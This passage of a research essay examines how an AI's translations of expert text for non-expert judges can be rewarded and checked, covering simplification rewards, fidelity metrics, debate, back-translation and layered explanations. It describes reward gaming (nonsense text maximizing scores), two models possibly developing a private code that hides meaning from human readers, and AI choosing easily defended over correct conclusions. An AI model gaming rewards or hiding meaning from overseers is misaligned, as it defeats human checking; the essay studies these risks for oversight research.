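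When asked about cholesterol drugs, the trained model named statins but merged the other classes, such as fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. Someone who can't take statins would lose the information they needed. The accuracy test does not count false statements, and it measures what a model can extract from an answer, which may differ from what a patient understands.

Some rewards are even further from measuring fidelity. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) rewards length up to 50 words, varied vocabulary and the presence of punctuation. Fifty different words in random order, followed by a full stop, would receive the maximum reward. The researchers acknowledge that the reward ignores medical correctness, and they rely on the model's earlier training for accuracy.

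*Right at My Level* (2026) comes closer to the two-part reward by scoring the share of content words at or below the reader's level, whether the meaning survives, and whether the text is coherent. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims to preserve the core meaning, but its model works on fragments that average 24 words, so it can't take account of a later paragraph that qualifies a claim.

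### Spreading information evenly

Another kind of training targets compressed prose. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, start from the theory that people prefer language in which information arrives at a fairly steady rate. They measure a word's information by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it in context. For each group of three neighbouring words (strictly, tokens) with surprisals *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, they calculate:

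|*s*₁ − 2*s*₂ + *s*₃|

The reward falls as the average of these values rises. Surprisals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give an average of 0, because the increase is steady. Surprisals of 2, 2, 8 and 2 give an average of 9, because one word carries much more information than the words around it. The reward also rises with the range of surprisal across the whole text, since a long text may contain both easy and difficult parts.

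Li and Xu trained two small models, Llama and Mistral, and their method did about as well as an existing one on general tests of helpfulness. The Llama model's win rate against a reference model was 46% before training, 21% after training with a stricter reward for evenness, and 63% with the revised reward. When the researchers rewarded only overall evenness in Mistral, its average response grew from 1,500 tokens to 7,221. They note that "lengthy nonsense" makes the score more even.

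AI models judged these tests, so the results don't show whether people understood the responses better. Li and Xu did not measure factual errors either. Even if the method makes prose easier to read, it doesn't train a model to keep a three-point margin instead of writing the smoother "works just as well."

### How programs measure fidelity

You and Guo (2025), in *PlainQAFact*, compare several automatic measures, most of which work in one of three ways.

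Entailment measures use a trained model to check whether the source implies each part of the plain version. A good measure would flag "works just as well", since non-inferiority doesn't imply it. But a check in this direction cannot detect omissions. "The researchers compared two drugs" would pass even though it leaves out the result, because the source implies it.

Question-answering measures generate questions and compare the answers from the two texts. A program that writes its questions from the plain version might produce "How well does the new drug work?", but it is unlikely to produce a question about the margin, which that version omits. Questions written from the source can reveal the omission if one of them concerns the margin.

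Claim-matching measures split the plain version into claims, score each claim against its best match in the source, and average the scores. "Works just as well" might closely match the sentence about non-inferiority, because both compare the same two drugs and neither says that one is better.

All of these measures have trouble with added explanations. Annotators with biomedical training, recruited by You and Guo, labeled 2,740 sentences from plain-language summaries that scientists had written. They classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that added to the abstract, and about two-thirds of those had no support in the abstract. A reward that compared summaries only with the abstract could penalize the definitions non-experts need.

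You and Guo's own program first sorts sentences into simplifications and explanations, then checks simplifications against the abstract and explanations against both the abstract and medical reference works. It outperformed the existing measures in every comparison. However, much of the test involved telling accurate summaries from versions in which GPT-4o had made every sentence wrong. That is much easier than finding one lost qualification, so the result doesn't show how closely the program would agree with an expert about the phrase "works just as well".

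Experts also disagree with one another. When the annotators labeled sentences as simplifications or explanations, their kappa was 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how common the two labels were, this means they agreed on about 72% of sentences, compared with 51% by chance. They did not judge whether the sentences were accurate, so their agreement on accuracy could be higher or lower.

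The program's score is an average over sentences, which can hide a serious error. The summaries had about 14 sentences each, so if "works just as well" scored 0.8 instead of 1, the average would fall by less than 1.5 percentage points. *MedReadCtrl* (2025) warns that seemingly minor distortions can lead to serious miscommunication about diagnosis and treatment.

A reward could instead depend on what a reader does with the text. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trains a model to summarize information for a listener and rewards it when the communication succeeds. For translation, a second model could read the plain version and answer the judge's question, and the translator would be rewarded if that answer matched the one an expert gave after reading the original. The penalty for leaving out the margin would then match the seriousness of the error. But training would need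 many expert answers, much as prover-verifier training needs problems with known solutions. The translator might also keep only the qualifications that its training questions tested.

### Checking a translation without reading the original

The main objection to relying on a translation is that the judges who need it can't check it against the original. Pamuk raises a similar concern about government algorithms in *Beyond Transparency*. Common ways of explaining their decisions are supposed to empower people but can leave them dependent on experts, and Pamuk proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinize those in power.

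Checking a translation is often easier than checking an argument. A statistician can see that "works just as well" overstates "non-inferior" without knowing whether the trial was run honestly or the drug is safe. Researchers could therefore have experts test the translator even on questions those experts could not settle.

Experts could start by spot-checking translations at random. If they found no serious error in 300, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors was below about 1%. That might justify using the translator, but almost 1,000 of every 100,000 translations could still be faulty, and the spot checks wouldn't identify which ones. The estimate also applies only to texts like those in the sample, and it is of little use for arguments that no human expert understands.

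Experts are good at noticing lost content but may overlook a passage that outsiders can't follow. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields therefore rate how understandable and simple a model's version is, and experts then correct it.

In a debate, an opponent can also challenge the translation. This is promising because any change that leads to the wrong verdict hurts the side defending the right answer, so that side has a reason to object. The judge can check some objections without expertise. For example, if the opponent quotes "within a three-point margin" from the expert text, the judge can see that the plain version mentions no margin and ask why.

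The judge will find it harder to decide whether the omission matters. A dishonest debater could object to every harmless simplification, and an honest one might miss a serious change if both debaters are copies of the model that did the translation. In Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, pointing out a shift in meaning did not reliably persuade judges. In consultancy, there is no opponent to object.

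Another check is back-translation, in which a second model that hasn't seen the original turns the plain version back into expert language. The judge or a program then compares the result with the original. For example, the second model might turn "works just as well" into "equivalent efficacy". The judge may not understand this phrase or the original one, but can see that they differ and ask for an explanation.

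This method can raise false alarms, since experts often have several ways to make the same point. Translation also tends to replace unusual wording with common forms, as Clark and colleagues note, so a precise but uncommon qualification could disappear on the way back even if the plain version had kept it. The method can also miss errors. A second model that has read many drug trials might guess that "works just as well" stands for "non-inferior" and restore a qualification that human readers never saw.

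Back-translation would be riskier as a training reward. If both models were rewarded for a close match, they could develop a code in which "just as well" meant non-inferior and "equally well" meant equivalent. The back-translation would then match the original perfectly, but human readers would not know that the two phrases meant different things.

Layered text avoids part of the problem by keeping the original wording beside its explanation:

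| Original wording | Explanation |
|---|---|
| non-inferior | not worse than the old drug by more than an agreed amount |
| within a three-point margin | the agreed amount is three fewer cures per 100 patients |

If explanations are added to the expert's text and all the original wording is kept, a specialist or an opponent can check each explanation against the words it explains, and the judge can search for the term. Panigrahi and August cite earlier work on adding definitions to scientific papers at the point where readers need them. The layout also separates the added explanations from the original's claims, which You and Guo's annotators often found hard to tell apart.

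An explanation can still be wrong, and a hurried judge may read only the explanation column. Bullock and colleagues found that definitions available on hover did not make technical paragraphs feel easier to read. When the original is compressed, the explanation also has to supply missing steps, which may have no matching words in the original.

Layered text looks like the best starting point, because the other checks work better when the original wording is still there. Spot checks can then estimate how often the explanations are wrong, and an opponent can dispute individual ones. Back-translation is more useful for flagging passages for closer review than for approving a translation. The judge still has to trust someone about what the words mean, but has more ways to find out if that person is wrong.

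### When explaining to outsiders distorts the reasons

Even perfect translations might not remove every problem with asking experts to explain themselves. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen argues that people need experts because experts understand things that others do not. If experts have to justify their decisions to outsiders, some may make up reasons that sound acceptable. Nguyen thinks it is worse when experts are unwilling or unable to deceive, because they may then act only on reasons the public can understand, and so stop using much of their expertise. Nguyen builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view, discussed in an interview with the Prindle Institute, that trust and transparency are in tension.

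Suppose a doctor prefers the new, non-inferior antibiotic because the doctor has found that patients are more likely to finish the course. If a manager demands a simple justification and objects to "up to three fewer cures in 100", the doctor may go back to the old drug, even if the new one works better for patients who would otherwise stop early. Similarly, if training rewards an AI system only for arguments that outsiders accept in plain language, the system may learn to choose conclusions that are easy to defend over correct ones.

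Translating afterwards removes some of this pressure, because the expert can reason and write for other specialists while someone else writes the plain version. Kim and Lee separated their solver and translator for a similar reason. But the pressure returns if the expert's or AI system's reward depends on the judge's verdict on the plain version.

The best answer to Nguyen is that a justification doesn't have to describe how the expert reached the decision. A dermatologist may recognize a disease at a glance and be unable to list the signs. But if biopsies have confirmed 95% of the dermatologist's past diagnoses, a patient has good reason to trust the dermatologist without that list. The dermatologist can offer this track record as a plain and true reason without working any differently. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* similarly warns that different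 kinds of transparency can backfire in different ways. Asking experts to state their conclusions and qualifications in full differs from asking them to reconstruct their thinking.

This answer works less well where nobody can check the results. There may be no way to test a new argument about whether an AI system is safe, as a biopsy tests a diagnosis, until it is too late. Requiring reasons that outsiders can follow may then exclude some good arguments, but without that requirement, outsiders have to rely on the expert's word.

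Relying on the expert's word also has drawbacks. Moore (2018) describes a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients might kill themselves, although they had no evidence for this. If those doctors had needed to explain their silence to outsiders, someone could have asked for the evidence.
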